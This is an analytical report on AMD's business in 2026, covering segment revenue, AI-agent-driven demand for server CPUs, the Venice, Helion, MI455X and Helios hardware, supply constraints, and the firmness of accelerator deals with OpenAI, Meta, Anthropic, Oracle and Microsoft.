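AMD's other businesses added slightly to its year-over-year revenue growth in the second quarter and reduced it slightly in the third. The table shows how much each one's revenue rose or fell from the same quarter of 2025.

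| Business | Change in revenue, Q2 2026 | Change in revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center | +$3,478 million (+107%) | +$4,205 million (+97%) |
| PC chips | +$563 million (+23%) | +$199 million (+7%) |
| Gaming | −$343 million (−31%) | −$525 million (−40%) |
| Embedded | +$153 million (+19%) | +$252 million (+29%) |
| **AMD total** | **+$3,851 million (+50%)** | **+$4,131 million (+45%)** |

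The Data Center segment accounted for 90% of AMD's growth in the second quarter. Combined revenue from the other businesses rose 8% that quarter but fell 1.5% in the third, when the Data Center segment added more revenue than the company as a whole did.

AMD had record sales of laptop processors in the spring, and sales of Ryzen Pro, its line for business computers, rose more than 50%. Gaming revenue fell mainly because console makers ordered fewer of the custom chips AMD designs for them, as usually happens late in a console generation. Graphics card sales also fell, because expensive components had pushed up prices.

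AMD reports PC and gaming chips as one segment, and that segment's profit fell even while its revenue was rising. Its operating income was $582 million in the second quarter, down from $767 million a year earlier. Hu attributed the drop to spending on marketing and new products. In the third quarter, operating income was $573 million, down from $867 million a year earlier.

The Embedded segment is small but very profitable. In the second quarter, it had its fastest growth in more than three years, and its operating margin rose from 33% to 40%. Some of the growth came from data centers. Su told analysts that hyperscalers and networking companies were buying more of AMD's embedded CPUs to control data center equipment. AMD counts those sales under Embedded, so the $6.7 billion slightly understates how much of its revenue depends on data centers.

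PCs will likely be a weaker source of growth. Kovar reported that sales to PC buyers slowed late in the third quarter as memory and other components became more expensive, and that AMD is planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

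## Why did AI raise demand for AMD's server processors?

Server CPUs probably still bring in more than half of AMD's data center revenue, and their sales grew much faster in 2026 than the company had expected. In November 2025, AMD forecast that the whole server CPU market would grow about 18% a year. By July 2026, it had raised that forecast to more than 50%. The company attributes most of the increase to AI agents.

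### Three uses for a server CPU

In slides from its July launch, AMD (2026) divided server CPUs into three groups by the work they do. The oldest is general computing, which covers websites, databases, storage and business software. AI adds to this work indirectly, since an AI service also needs web servers and databases. Lisa Su said on the May earnings call that this part of the market was growing by a low double-digit percentage a year (AMD, 2026).

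Host processors, which feed data and work to accelerators, need fast cores and fast connections more than they need many cores. Demand for host processors rises with the number of accelerators, including those made by companies other than AMD. For example, Kovar reported that OpenAI chose AMD's Turin as the host CPU for its first custom accelerators.

The newest use for these processors is running the programs that AI agents call on. AMD calls the servers for this work "sandboxes", after the isolated environments where an agent's code runs so that its mistakes can't damage anything outside. A data center may run thousands of sandboxes at once, so buyers want as many good cores as possible per watt.

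### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a store manager asks an AI agent why customers returned so many jackets in October. The agent might work like this:

| Step | What happens | Where the work runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A web server checks the manager's login. The agent program adds instructions and a list of available tools to the question. | CPU |
| 2. Model call | The AI model reads the question and asks for October's sales and returns. | Accelerator, fed by a host CPU |
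| 3. Tool call | The agent program reads the model's output, checks that the manager may see the data and sends a query to the database. | CPU |
| 4. Database query | The database finds the matching records and adds them up. | CPU |
| 5. Model call | The model reads the totals and writes a short program to compare sizes and suppliers. | Accelerator, fed by a host CPU |
| 6. Code run | The agent program opens a sandbox, runs the code and collects the output. | CPU |
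| 7. Model call | The model finds that most returns were one size from one supplier, and writes the answer. | Accelerator, fed by a host CPU |

Four of the seven steps run entirely on CPUs, and the other three need a host CPU. Answering a simple chatbot question takes only the first two steps. If the code in step 6 fails, the agent goes back to step 5 and tries again. An agent that writes software may do this many times. An agent may also start other agents to work on parts of the task.

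An agent's steps take different amounts of computing, so the number of steps doesn't measure how much computing a task needs. Model calls occupy other, far more expensive chips. A database query may need one CPU core for a fraction of a second, while compiling and testing a large program can keep dozens of cores busy for minutes. The number of CPUs needed therefore depends heavily on what people use agents for.

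Su told analysts in May that data centers used to install one CPU for every four or eight accelerators. She saw the ratio moving toward one to one, though it was "very hard to call exactly." AMD's Helios rack still has one CPU for every four accelerators, so most of the extra CPUs would have to go into separate servers.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether this growth would come at the expense of accelerators. Su called it largely additional, but said CPUs would use a larger share of each gigawatt a customer installs. Where electricity is the limiting factor, giving more power to CPUs leaves less for accelerators, so the growth can't be entirely additional.

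### How did the forecast rise from $60 billion to $220 billion?

AMD's July slides put the server CPU market at about $26 billion in 2025. All three of AMD's recent forecasts for 2030 fit that starting point, so only the growth rate changed. The last column shows the market's size in 2027 if it grew at a steady rate.

| Date of forecast | Growth per year | Market in 2030 | Implied market in 2027 |
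|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 18% | about $60 billion | $36 billion |
| May 2026 | more than 35% | over $120 billion | $48 billion |
| July 2026 | more than 50% | about $220 billion | $61 billion |

On the July forecast, the market would reach in 2027 the size that AMD had expected for 2030 only eight months earlier.

The November figure was already an increase. Su later said that during 2025 AMD had seen the first signs that AI was raising demand for CPUs. For the May forecast, AMD asked customers about their longer-term plans and estimated how much CPU work different AI tasks create. Su said that enterprises and every major cloud provider wanted more CPUs.

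AMD gave less specific evidence for the July increase. Its slides show the number of tokens that AI models process each month rising 158-fold in two years, but this is weak evidence of CPU demand because models process tokens mainly on accelerators. In August, according to StatementDog's transcript, Su said demand for both CPUs and accelerators was growing well above AMD's earlier expectations. She also said agent servers were the smallest of the three groups but would be the largest by 2030.

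Most of the forecast therefore depends on a use that is still small. Even if general computing had made up the whole $26 billion market in 2025 and grew 15% a year, it would reach only about $52 billion in 2030. Hosts and agents would have to supply the other $168 billion, more than three-quarters of the market.

AMD's server revenue rose more than 70% in the second quarter of 2026, and Intel's data center revenue rose a record 59%, according to *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). These figures, which don't depend on AMD's forecasts, suggest that the market was growing at least as fast as the July forecast requires. But one year of such growth is weak evidence for four more, especially when some of it comes from higher prices. Customers' plans are also less reliable in a shortage, because buyers who fear they won't get enough tend to ask for more than they need.

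### How far has AMD caught up with Intel?

The usual source for CPU market shares is Mercury Research, an Arizona firm that tracks shipments. Its best-known server figures cover only x86 chips, the type that AMD and Intel make. AMD's share has grown quickly:

| Quarter | AMD's share of x86 server CPUs sold | AMD's share of x86 server CPU revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 28% | 39.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 29–30% | 41.3% |
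| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 46.2% |

The 2025 figures come from HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share* and a later HotHardware report, which differ by about a percentage point on fourth-quarter unit share. The revenue share for early 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*. AMD's unit share had reached 35.5% by the third quarter, according to Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (2026).

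AMD's revenue share is much higher than its unit share because its average chip costs more, as PC Gamer's *AMD now owns 38.1% of the overall x86 CPU market* also noted. The first-quarter figures imply that the average AMD server CPU sold for about 73% more than the average Intel one. AMD sells many processors with very high core counts, which cost more.

Intel's limited supply helped AMD. In January 2026 Intel warned that its supply would be at its lowest in the first quarter. Mercury found that Intel's server shipments that quarter were about the same as a year earlier, while AMD's had risen strongly. Flat shipments in such a strong market suggest that Intel could not make enough chips, although some customers may have preferred AMD's.

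AMD's gains slowed as Intel recovered. AMD added about three points of unit share in the first quarter, but only 2.3 points over the next two quarters combined. Martin also reported that Intel was signing more long-term supply agreements, and a senior executive at a company that builds systems with both firms' chips had begun to hear more from Intel's sales teams.

AMD aims to take more than half of server CPU revenue. It is already close to passing Intel in total revenue. Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* reported that AMD forecast $17 billion for the fourth quarter, more than Intel's forecast.

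### Did AMD sell more chips, or more expensive ones?

In May, Su said AMD's server CPU growth had come much more from selling more chips than from higher prices, and that sales of its older fourth-generation CPUs were rising along with those of Turin. In the second quarter, unit sales and average prices both rose by double-digit percentages, with units rising faster.

Market data allow a rough estimate of what drove AMD's server CPU revenue growth. That growth is the product of growth in the industry's unit sales of x86 server CPUs, the change in AMD's share of those sales, and the change in AMD's average price. Industry unit sales rose more than 10% in the first quarter, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*, and 20% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. The change in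 average price below is the part of AMD's revenue growth that the other two factors don't explain.

| Compared with a year earlier | Industry units | AMD's share of units | AMD's average price | AMD's server revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | × 1.10 | × 1.22 | × 1.12 | × 1.5 |
| Q3 2026 | × 1.20 | × 1.28 | × 1.30 | × 2.0 |

AMD therefore sold about a third more server CPUs in the first quarter than a year earlier, and about 50% more in the third. Volume still contributed more than price to sales growth in the third quarter, but price contributed much more than it had in the first. AMD said only that sales had "more than doubled", so the price increase may have been larger than 30%. If the starting share is off by one percentage point, the result changes by about five percentage points.

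Another estimate is similar. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026) reports 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter. If AMD sold 35.5% of them, it sold about 2.9 million, for an average of at least about $1,550 each on revenue of $4.5 billion.

An average price can rise because customers buy more expensive chips, so AMD didn't necessarily charge 30% more for the same one. Hu attributed much of the earlier increase to customers choosing processors with more cores, and Su said AMD had also passed on some of its own higher costs. Intel's 59% revenue growth suggests that the whole market was moving the same way. HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* reported that the industry sold nearly 20% more x86 server CPUs in the second quarter. Intel was losing share, so its unit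 sales must have grown by less than that, and higher prices, costlier models or other products must explain most of its revenue growth.

AI is only part of the reason for AMD's growth. The industry sold a fifth more server CPUs, and the rest of AMD's growth came from gaining market share and earning more per chip. AI probably helped raise prices too, by adding demand when chips were scarce.

### What limited AMD's supply?

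Su told analysts in August that supply had been tight all year because customers had not forecast much of the demand. To make more server CPUs, AMD needs more wafers, packaging capacity and substrates (the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the server), and a shortage of any one of these delays the finished product.

AMD expected server revenue to grow more than 80% in the second half of 2026. (StatementDog's machine-made transcript of Su's prepared remarks has "more than 8%", but this is a transcription error, and Su said over 80% when answering questions.) Third-quarter growth then exceeded 100%, which suggests that AMD found additional supply sooner than it expected. For 2027, AMD forecast growth of more than 70% and better supply, because customers now plan further ahead.

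AMD builds its server CPUs from chiplets, small pieces of silicon combined in one package. Its Venice CPUs use TSMC's new 2-nanometer process for some chiplets and an older 6-nanometer process for others. Su said this reduces the number of scarce 2-nanometer wafers AMD needs.

### Venice and Helion

Venice has up to 256 cores, compared with 192 for Turin. Each core can run two streams of instructions, called threads, so one processor can run up to 512 threads. AMD estimates that Venice does 1.8 times as much work as Turin on SPECint, a standard test of general computing, which works out to about 35% more per core. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read and write data, is 2.6 times as high, which helps supply the additional cores with data.

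The family includes more than 30 processors. The 256-core model suits agent sandboxes, and a version with faster cores is meant for hosting accelerators. Another member, Verano, is the first EPYC that AMD designed specifically for AI systems, and it will accompany the company's next accelerators in 2027.

AMD began to earn revenue from Venice only in the third quarter. Kovar reported that manufacturers had committed to more than 240 server designs for Venice, 20% more than for Turin, but that cloud companies would not offer the processor to customers until early 2027.

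On October 12, AMD introduced Helion, a design for a rack filled with CPUs, at a conference in San Jose (Schroth, 2026, *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores*). It follows a design from the Open Compute Project, a group that shares plans for data center hardware, and server manufacturers will build the racks (Gibson, 2026, *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale*). Customers can install Helion alone or beside Helios (Killian, 2026, *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*).

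The rack in the first announcements had 32,768 cores, or 128 of the largest Venice processors. By November, Su was describing a rack with up to 144 processors, or 36,864 cores. The Tom's Hardware article *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* said in October that racks would ship in 2027, but three weeks later Su said the first would ship by the end of 2026.

A customer could reach Su's one-to-one ratio of CPUs to accelerators by adding Helion racks to Helios racks. Eight Helios racks hold 576 accelerators and 144 CPUs, and three full Helion racks would supply the other 432 CPUs needed.

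With separate racks, however, data has to cross the network each time an agent moves between the model and its tools. Analysts told Thomas (2026, *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*) that moving agents' work to other racks could keep accelerators busier, but the network this requires might offset some of the savings. A mixed version of Helion with up to 16 GPUs would keep some of this traffic inside one rack. Udinmwen (2026, *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*) noted that AMD's presentation gave no figures for power or cooling, so buyers could not yet work out what a rack would cost to run.

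### How strong is the competition?

In its July slides, AMD claims, based on its own comparisons, that Venice does up to 2.3 times as much work per watt as Intel's sixth-generation server chips. Intel is also pursuing customers who want many cores at low power. In October 2025 it previewed Clearwater Forest, a server processor with up to 288 small cores.

Arm-based CPUs may be a bigger long-term threat. Arm licenses a different instruction set from x86, and companies can use it to design their own processors. Amazon has Graviton, Google has Axion and Microsoft has Cobalt. A cloud company that designs its own chip can fit it to its data centers and avoid paying AMD's or Intel's profit margin. The main obstacle is software, because programs written for x86 usually must at least be recompiled to run on Arm.

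Nvidia makes an Arm-based CPU called Vera, which it uses in its own AI racks. A customer who buys one of those racks doesn't need a host processor from AMD. Nvidia also offers Vera without accelerators, in racks that AMD's slides list at 22,528 cores.

AMD's slides show Venice reaching up to 1.2 times Vera's single-core speed and doing up to 2.2 times as much total work. The single-core result comes from a 96-core Venice, while the total-work result comes from the 256-core model. The 256-core model has 2.9 times as many cores as the 88-core Vera, so each Vera core did about 30% more work in that test. Buyers who care about the speed of each agent could reasonably choose differently from those who want to run as many agents as possible.

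Arm's growth also makes AMD's x86 share less informative. TweakTown reported that Arm server shipments nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, while x86 shipments grew just over 10%. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the research firm IDC, found that servers without x86 processors accounted for 44.8% of server revenue in the second quarter. That figure overstates Arm's share of CPU sales because it includes the full price of each system. The full price of a rack of Nvidia accelerators with Arm hosts counts as non-x86 revenue, even though the CPUs are a small part of its cost.

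Su expects large cloud companies to use both kinds of CPU, and told analysts in May that those with their own designs were still buying many CPUs from suppliers such as AMD. The growth in AMD's cloud sales supports this for 2026, but customers buy whatever they can get in a shortage. They will have more choice once supply improves, which AMD expects in 2027.

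## How do AMD's AI accelerators and the Helios rack work?

AMD forecasts that its data center revenue will more than double in 2027. The forecast depends on accelerator sales growing even faster than server CPU sales, and AMD is counting on the MI455X accelerator and the Helios rack for that growth. Both have a lot of fast memory, because memory often determines how quickly an AI model can answer.

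### Why does memory often limit inference?

For each token of an answer, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights fill 200 gigabytes (GB) and the chip needs all of them for every token. AMD's MI355X accelerator can read 8,000 GB a second, so the ceiling for one user is:

8,000 ÷ 200 = 40 tokens per second

The newer MI455X can read 23,300 GB a second, which raises the ceiling to about 117 tokens.

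Faster arithmetic would hardly help this user, because the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle at this speed. If each weight takes up one byte, the model has 200 billion weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so one token takes about 400 billion calculations. Forty tokens a second therefore require 16 trillion calculations a second, or about 0.3% of the MI355X's peak speed for one-byte numbers.

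Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip. The chip reads a block of weights, applies it to every user's current token, and then moves on to the next block. If the chip had to read only the weights, 50 users could each get 40 tokens a second, for a total of 2,000.

The chip also has to read something separate for each user. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, known as the key-value (KV) cache. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer. If each user's cache takes up 1 GB, the limits look like this:

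| Users at once | Data read per token | MI355X, tokens per second for each user | MI355X, total | MI455X, tokens per second for each user | MI455X, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 GB | 40 | 40 | 116 | 116 |
| 88 | 288 GB | 28 | 2,440 | 81 | 7,120 |
| 232 | 432 GB | does not fit | – | 54 | 12,510 |

The MI355X's memory is full at 88 users, while the MI455X has room for 232. With 232 users, the MI455X's total output is about five times the MI355X's maximum, although its bandwidth is only 2.9 times as high. The rest of the gain comes from the extra memory, which holds more conversations. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* also calls memory capacity and bandwidth crucial for keeping weights and KV caches close to the chip.

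Even with its memory full, the MI455X in this example would use only about a quarter of its peak arithmetic speed. Real chips don't reach their peak memory or arithmetic figures, so actual output would be lower.

Arithmetic speed matters more when a model reads a question. The chip has the whole text from the start, so it can process many tokens each time it reads the weights. Training works the same way because it also uses existing text.

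### How does the MI455X differ from the MI355X?

AMD launched the MI355X, part of the MI350 series, in June 2025 and lists its typical power use as 1,400 watts. Customers usually install it in servers that hold eight. AMD designed the MI455X, which needs liquid cooling, specifically for Helios.

The table uses AMD's specifications. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to process.

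| | MI355X | MI455X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM3E | 432 GB of HBM4 | × 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes a second | 23.3 terabytes a second | × 2.9 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers | 10.1 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops | × 4 |
| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers | 5 petaflops | 20.1 petaflops | × 4 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 2.5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | × 2 |
| Peak speed, 64-bit numbers | 0.079 petaflops | 0.005 petaflops | ÷ 16 |
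| TSMC manufacturing process | 3 and 6 nanometers | 2 and 3 nanometers | |
| Transistors | 185 billion | 320 billion | × 1.7 |

ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* found that the MI455X's final memory bandwidth is about 21% higher than AMD originally projected, while the other main specifications stayed close to what AMD had projected. The MI455X has 12 stacks of memory, compared with eight in the MI355X, and each HBM4 stack has twice as many data connections as the older type, which triples the total number of connections. Each connection runs slightly slower than before, according to ServeTheHome, so total bandwidth rises a little less than threefold.

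AMD gave up most of the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for precise simulations but AI models rarely use. It is making a separate accelerator for those simulations, the MI430X, and expects it to be available in 2027.

In its July announcement, AMD claimed that the MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens a second as the MI355X, based on its own tests with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The chip's memory and arithmetic improved by far less. One likely reason for the gap is that such ratios depend on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. In the 200 GB example, suppose every user must get at least 39 tokens a second. The MI355X could then serve only five users at once, and the MI455X could serve 232, or 46 times as many. If 25 tokens a second were enough, the ratio would fall to less than three. Faster links between chips probably also helped in AMD's tests.

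### Why do large models need many chips to act as one?

The largest models have trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill 1,000 GB, so storing them takes three MI455X chips, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations.

Dividing a model among chips can also make it faster, because the chips all read their parts at the same time. If eight MI455X chips shared the 200 GB model equally, each would have to read only 25 GB per token, and the ceiling for one user would rise from about 117 tokens a second to 932. But the chips then have to exchange and combine partial results many times for every token, which can use up most of the time saved if the links between them are slow.

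Many large models add to this traffic with a design called mixture of experts, in which the model has many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces the data to read for a single user. With thousands of users, however, different tokens need different experts, so most of the weights are in use at any moment. Operators spread the experts over many chips, and each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

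AMD's earlier accelerators could share memory at high speed only within a server of eight chips. According to AMD's white paper on the MI455X, the MI355X has 1.07 terabytes a second of bandwidth to the other chips in its server, but only about a tenth of that over the network to chips elsewhere. The MI455X has 3.6 terabytes a second to the 71 other chips in its rack and 0.6 to chips outside it. These figures add both directions together. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* judged that for two generations only Nvidia's links had given top performance on mixture-of-experts models spread over many chips, and that AMD had now caught up in link speed.

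### What is inside a Helios rack?

Helios has 18 compute trays, which slide into the cabinet like drawers. Each tray contains four MI455X accelerators, one 96-core Venice CPU and 1 terabyte of ordinary memory for the CPU. AMD (2026) says the rack's 72 accelerators have a combined 31 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of 2.9 exaflops (2,900 petaflops) for 4-bit numbers.

Six switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays on each side. They hold 12 switches, which pass data between the accelerators. Each accelerator has 36 links and connects three of them to every switch:

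12 switches × 3 links = 36 links

Any accelerator can therefore reach any other through a single switch, and all the routes are equally fast, which makes it easier for software to divide up the work. If one switch fails, each accelerator loses three of its 36 links, or about 8% of its bandwidth, and traffic can continue through the other 11 switches. A failed compute tray is more serious because the job running on it may have to restart from its last saved point, but AMD says other jobs in the rack can continue.

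The links use UALink over Ethernet, which sends messages between accelerators over a form of Ethernet, the most common computer networking technology. Many companies make Ethernet equipment, so customers depend less on one supplier. But Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could limit performance. Ordinary Ethernet has to handle many kinds of traffic over long distances, and the extra processing can delay each message. AMD's version carries only memory traffic between accelerators over short copper cables, so its circuits can be much simpler. That should reduce the delay, but AMD's white paper doesn't include a measurement of it.

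Larger jobs need several racks. To connect them, each accelerator can have up to three network cards, each running at 800 gigabits a second over standard Ethernet. A fully equipped rack has 216 network cards. Chips in different racks exchange messages instead of sharing memory, so operators try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack.

ServeTheHome reports that the rack's cooling system must remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat, or about 3.4 kilowatts for each accelerator and its share of the other parts. A 50-volt metal bar at the back of the rack distributes the power. At that voltage, 245 kilowatts requires a current of about 4,900 amperes, and AMD cools the bar with liquid too. The rack needs 385 liters of coolant a minute. If the coolant behaves roughly like water, it leaves the rack about 9°C warmer than it came in.

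The Helios cabinet is 1.2 meters wide and follows Open Rack Wide, a design Meta developed and shared through the Open Compute Project. The extra width leaves room for the cooling and power equipment. Workers can pull out a tray without unplugging cables by hand.

### Why sell whole racks?

AMD now describes the rack, rather than the chip or the server, as the basic unit of AI computing. A customer that buys Helios gets AMD's accelerators, CPUs and network cards together. A customer buying ordinary servers might combine AMD's accelerators with Intel's CPUs and another company's network cards.

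*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. That is about $69,000 to $76,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rack's other equipment, or roughly four times the average price of an AMD accelerator in the second quarter, based on Sharma's figures. Much of the increase probably comes from the newer chip and its larger memory, and the rest from that equipment.

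AMD's product page calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale", which means that companies such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro build the racks from AMD's plans and sell them under their own names. AMD gets only a share of the price, for the parts it supplies.

The rack price can also be compared with what AMD expects to earn from a gigawatt of equipment. If racks used the entire gigawatt, it would supply about 4,080 of them:

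1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 245 kilowatts = about 4,080 racks

At Mujtaba's prices, the racks would cost $20 billion to $22 billion. On the August call, the analyst Vivek Arya suggested that AMD would earn at least $15 billion per gigawatt. According to StatementDog, Lisa Su replied only that the amount is in the "double-digit billions". Arya's figure is compatible with the estimate based on Mujtaba's prices, since the rack builders take a share of the price and some of a data center's power goes to cooling and other equipment.

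Racks are harder to deliver than chips because a lack of one component, such as working switches, can make all 72 accelerators in a rack useless. The customer's building also has to be ready. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* points out that choosing an AI rack also means choosing a network, cooling, electrical distribution and rack size. A data center built for narrower, air-cooled racks may need expensive changes to fit Helios.

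To make this easier, AMD and the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric published a joint design for power and cooling. According to ABI Research's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), the design supports clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts. That is enough for about 42 Helios racks. A customer would need almost 100 such clusters to use a gigawatt.

AMD still sells individual accelerators, though SiliconANGLE's *AMD's AI engine shifts into higher gear* (2026) suggests otherwise. At the same July event, AMD launched the MI350P, an accelerator card that fits into existing servers, for customers who don't want to rebuild a data center.

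### Did Helios arrive on time?

AMD announced Helios at its annual AI conference in June 2025, and production began about a year later, as ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helios rack-scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit 2025* (2025) reported that AMD showed the design in Meta's wide rack format in October 2025. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* quotes Su telling analysts in November that AMD would start deploying OpenAI's first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

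By the July 2026 launch, Meta was testing its workloads on Helios racks. AMD said the racks were in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026).

ABI Research gave a much later timetable in its note on the same event. It expected engineering samples, the early units that customers use for testing, in the second half of 2026, and mass production only from the second quarter of 2027. AMD's public statements contradicted this. On August 4 Su repeated that Helios was in production and that the first shipments were on track for that quarter, and said customer demand was ahead of AMD's first forecast.

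AMD then met its own schedule for the first racks. On November 3, Su said AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running. OpenAI had planned to start in the fourth quarter. Kovar also quotes Su as saying that customers were running their latest models on the racks with "very strong performance", though this is AMD's description, not the customers'.

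These deliveries are hard to reconcile with a forecast of engineering samples for the rest of 2026. But Su didn't say how many racks were running, and a few racks at each of five customers would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 4,000 in a gigawatt. AMD planned a small start in the third quarter, a larger step in the fourth, another in early 2027 and further growth during that year. ABI Research may have been wrong about when production began but closer to right about when it would become very large.

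HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to start shipping their versions of Helios in the fourth quarter. Su expected that to raise deliveries substantially, so AMD's fourth-quarter results will be a better test of its ability to produce the racks in large numbers than the first ones were.

### What limits the supply of accelerators?

An MI455X combines chips from several production lines. TSMC uses its 2-nanometer process to make the eight chiplets that do the calculations, and a 3-nanometer process to make the others, which hold shared cache memory and connect the parts. AMD's Venice CPUs also need 2-nanometer wafers, so when these wafers are scarce, making more accelerators can leave fewer for CPUs.

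The next step is advanced packaging. The calculating chiplets sit on top of other chiplets, and a TSMC method called CoWoS-L connects these stacks to the 12 stacks of HBM beside them. Ordinary circuit boards can't fit this many connections in so little space. Packaging is risky because one bad joint can ruin a package full of expensive, working chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the hardest part to get. One Helios rack needs 864 stacks, and a gigawatt of racks needs about 3.5 million. An analyst on the November call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. Those deployments would need up to 10.6 million stacks if Helios racks used all the power.

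GamesBeat (2026) described the memory shortage as a constraint on AMD's business. In August, Arya asked Su whether AMD's heavy use of HBM exposed it to rising prices. Su answered that AMD had planned with memory makers for several years and had "very good visibility" into its HBM allocation for 2027. This suggests that AMD knows roughly how much memory it will get, but it doesn't show what AMD will pay. If memory prices rise and AMD can't raise its own, its profit on each accelerator will fall.

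Su said that the largest models benefit most from the extra memory, and that AMD could also offer accelerators with less memory to customers with medium-sized models. In the 200 GB example, an MI455X with 288 GB would have room for 88 users instead of 232. At the same bandwidth, its maximum output would fall by 43%, but each user would get answers faster.

AMD has meanwhile been building up inventory, which reached about $8.5 billion at the end of June. Chief financial officer Jean Hu attributed the buildup to strong data center demand. In August Su said AMD had enough supply to exceed its forecasts. In November she was still working with suppliers to get more wafers, packaging and memory, so AMD evidently thought it could sell more than it had already arranged to make.

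Early production also costs more. According to StatementDog's summary of the August call, AMD expected yields, the share of products that work, to improve as output increased, and Helios's profit margins to rise with them.

### What comes after the MI455X?

AMD plans to introduce a new rack every year. The next, Helios 500, is due in 2027 and will combine MI500 accelerators with Verano CPUs and new networking chips. The MI600 series is due in 2028.

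The MI500 racks will connect more accelerators into a single group, using both copper cables and optical links. Copper is cheap and reliable, but at these speeds it can carry a signal only a few meters. Optical links reach much farther, so chips in several racks could work together as closely as the 72 in one Helios rack do now.

AMD gave no memory size or calculating speed for the MI500 in its July announcement. Su told analysts in August that it would be the biggest improvement in the history of Instinct, and that inference performance was on track to increase more than 2,000 times in four years, or almost sevenfold a year. The MI455X's peak speed is only four times the MI355X's, so AMD must also be counting on larger groups of chips and better software. As with AMD's claim of 34 times, the result will depend heavily on how fast AMD requires each answer to be.

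Several customers are already working with AMD on plans for the MI500, but Anthropic will not begin installing its first gigawatt of MI450-series accelerators until the first half of 2027. AMD will therefore have to start producing MI500 racks while it is still increasing production of MI450 racks. Both are complex and will need large amounts of HBM and advanced packaging.

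## Who has agreed to buy AMD's AI systems, and how firm are the deals?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced plans to install a combined total of up to 14 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators. At 245 kilowatts and 72 accelerators per rack, that would be about 57,000 Helios racks and 4.1 million accelerators. Sharma estimated that AMD shipped 159,000 accelerators in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the three deals would take more than six years to fill. Microsoft and Oracle are also buying Helios, but their terms don't set the final size of their deployments.

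| Buyer | Announced | Size | Product | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 6, 2025 | 6 gigawatts | MI450 series, then later generations | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators at first | MI450 series | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | February 24, 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Several generations of Instinct | Second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 22, 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | MI455X in Helios racks | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
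| Microsoft | July 2026 | "At scale" | Helios racks | Second half of 2026 |

Adding up the five rows would probably count some racks twice. According to StatementDog's transcript, Lisa Su told analysts in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta will get their AMD computing through a number of cloud providers. A rack that Oracle or Microsoft buys may therefore be one that OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

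### What did each customer agree to?

OpenAI (2025) and AMD described their deal as a "6 gigawatt agreement", without the words "up to", but only the first gigawatt has both a specified product and a date. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*, the later gigawatts depend on delivery and performance milestones, so OpenAI can presumably slow its purchases if AMD's chips arrive late or underperform. AMD also isn't promising its investors six gigawatts. In the legal notice below the announcement, it lists the amount and timing among its forward-looking statements, which are expectations that may turn out wrong. Such notices are routine and don't mean that AMD doubts the deal.

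Investors also can't tell from AMD's securities filing how firm the OpenAI deal is. AMD (2025) attached the warrant it gave OpenAI, an agreement about registering the shares, and the press release, but not a purchase contract. That contract would show whether OpenAI has to buy a minimum amount each year, what it pays, and what it owes if it cancels. AMD normally doesn't require minimum purchases, though a deal of this size could easily be an exception.

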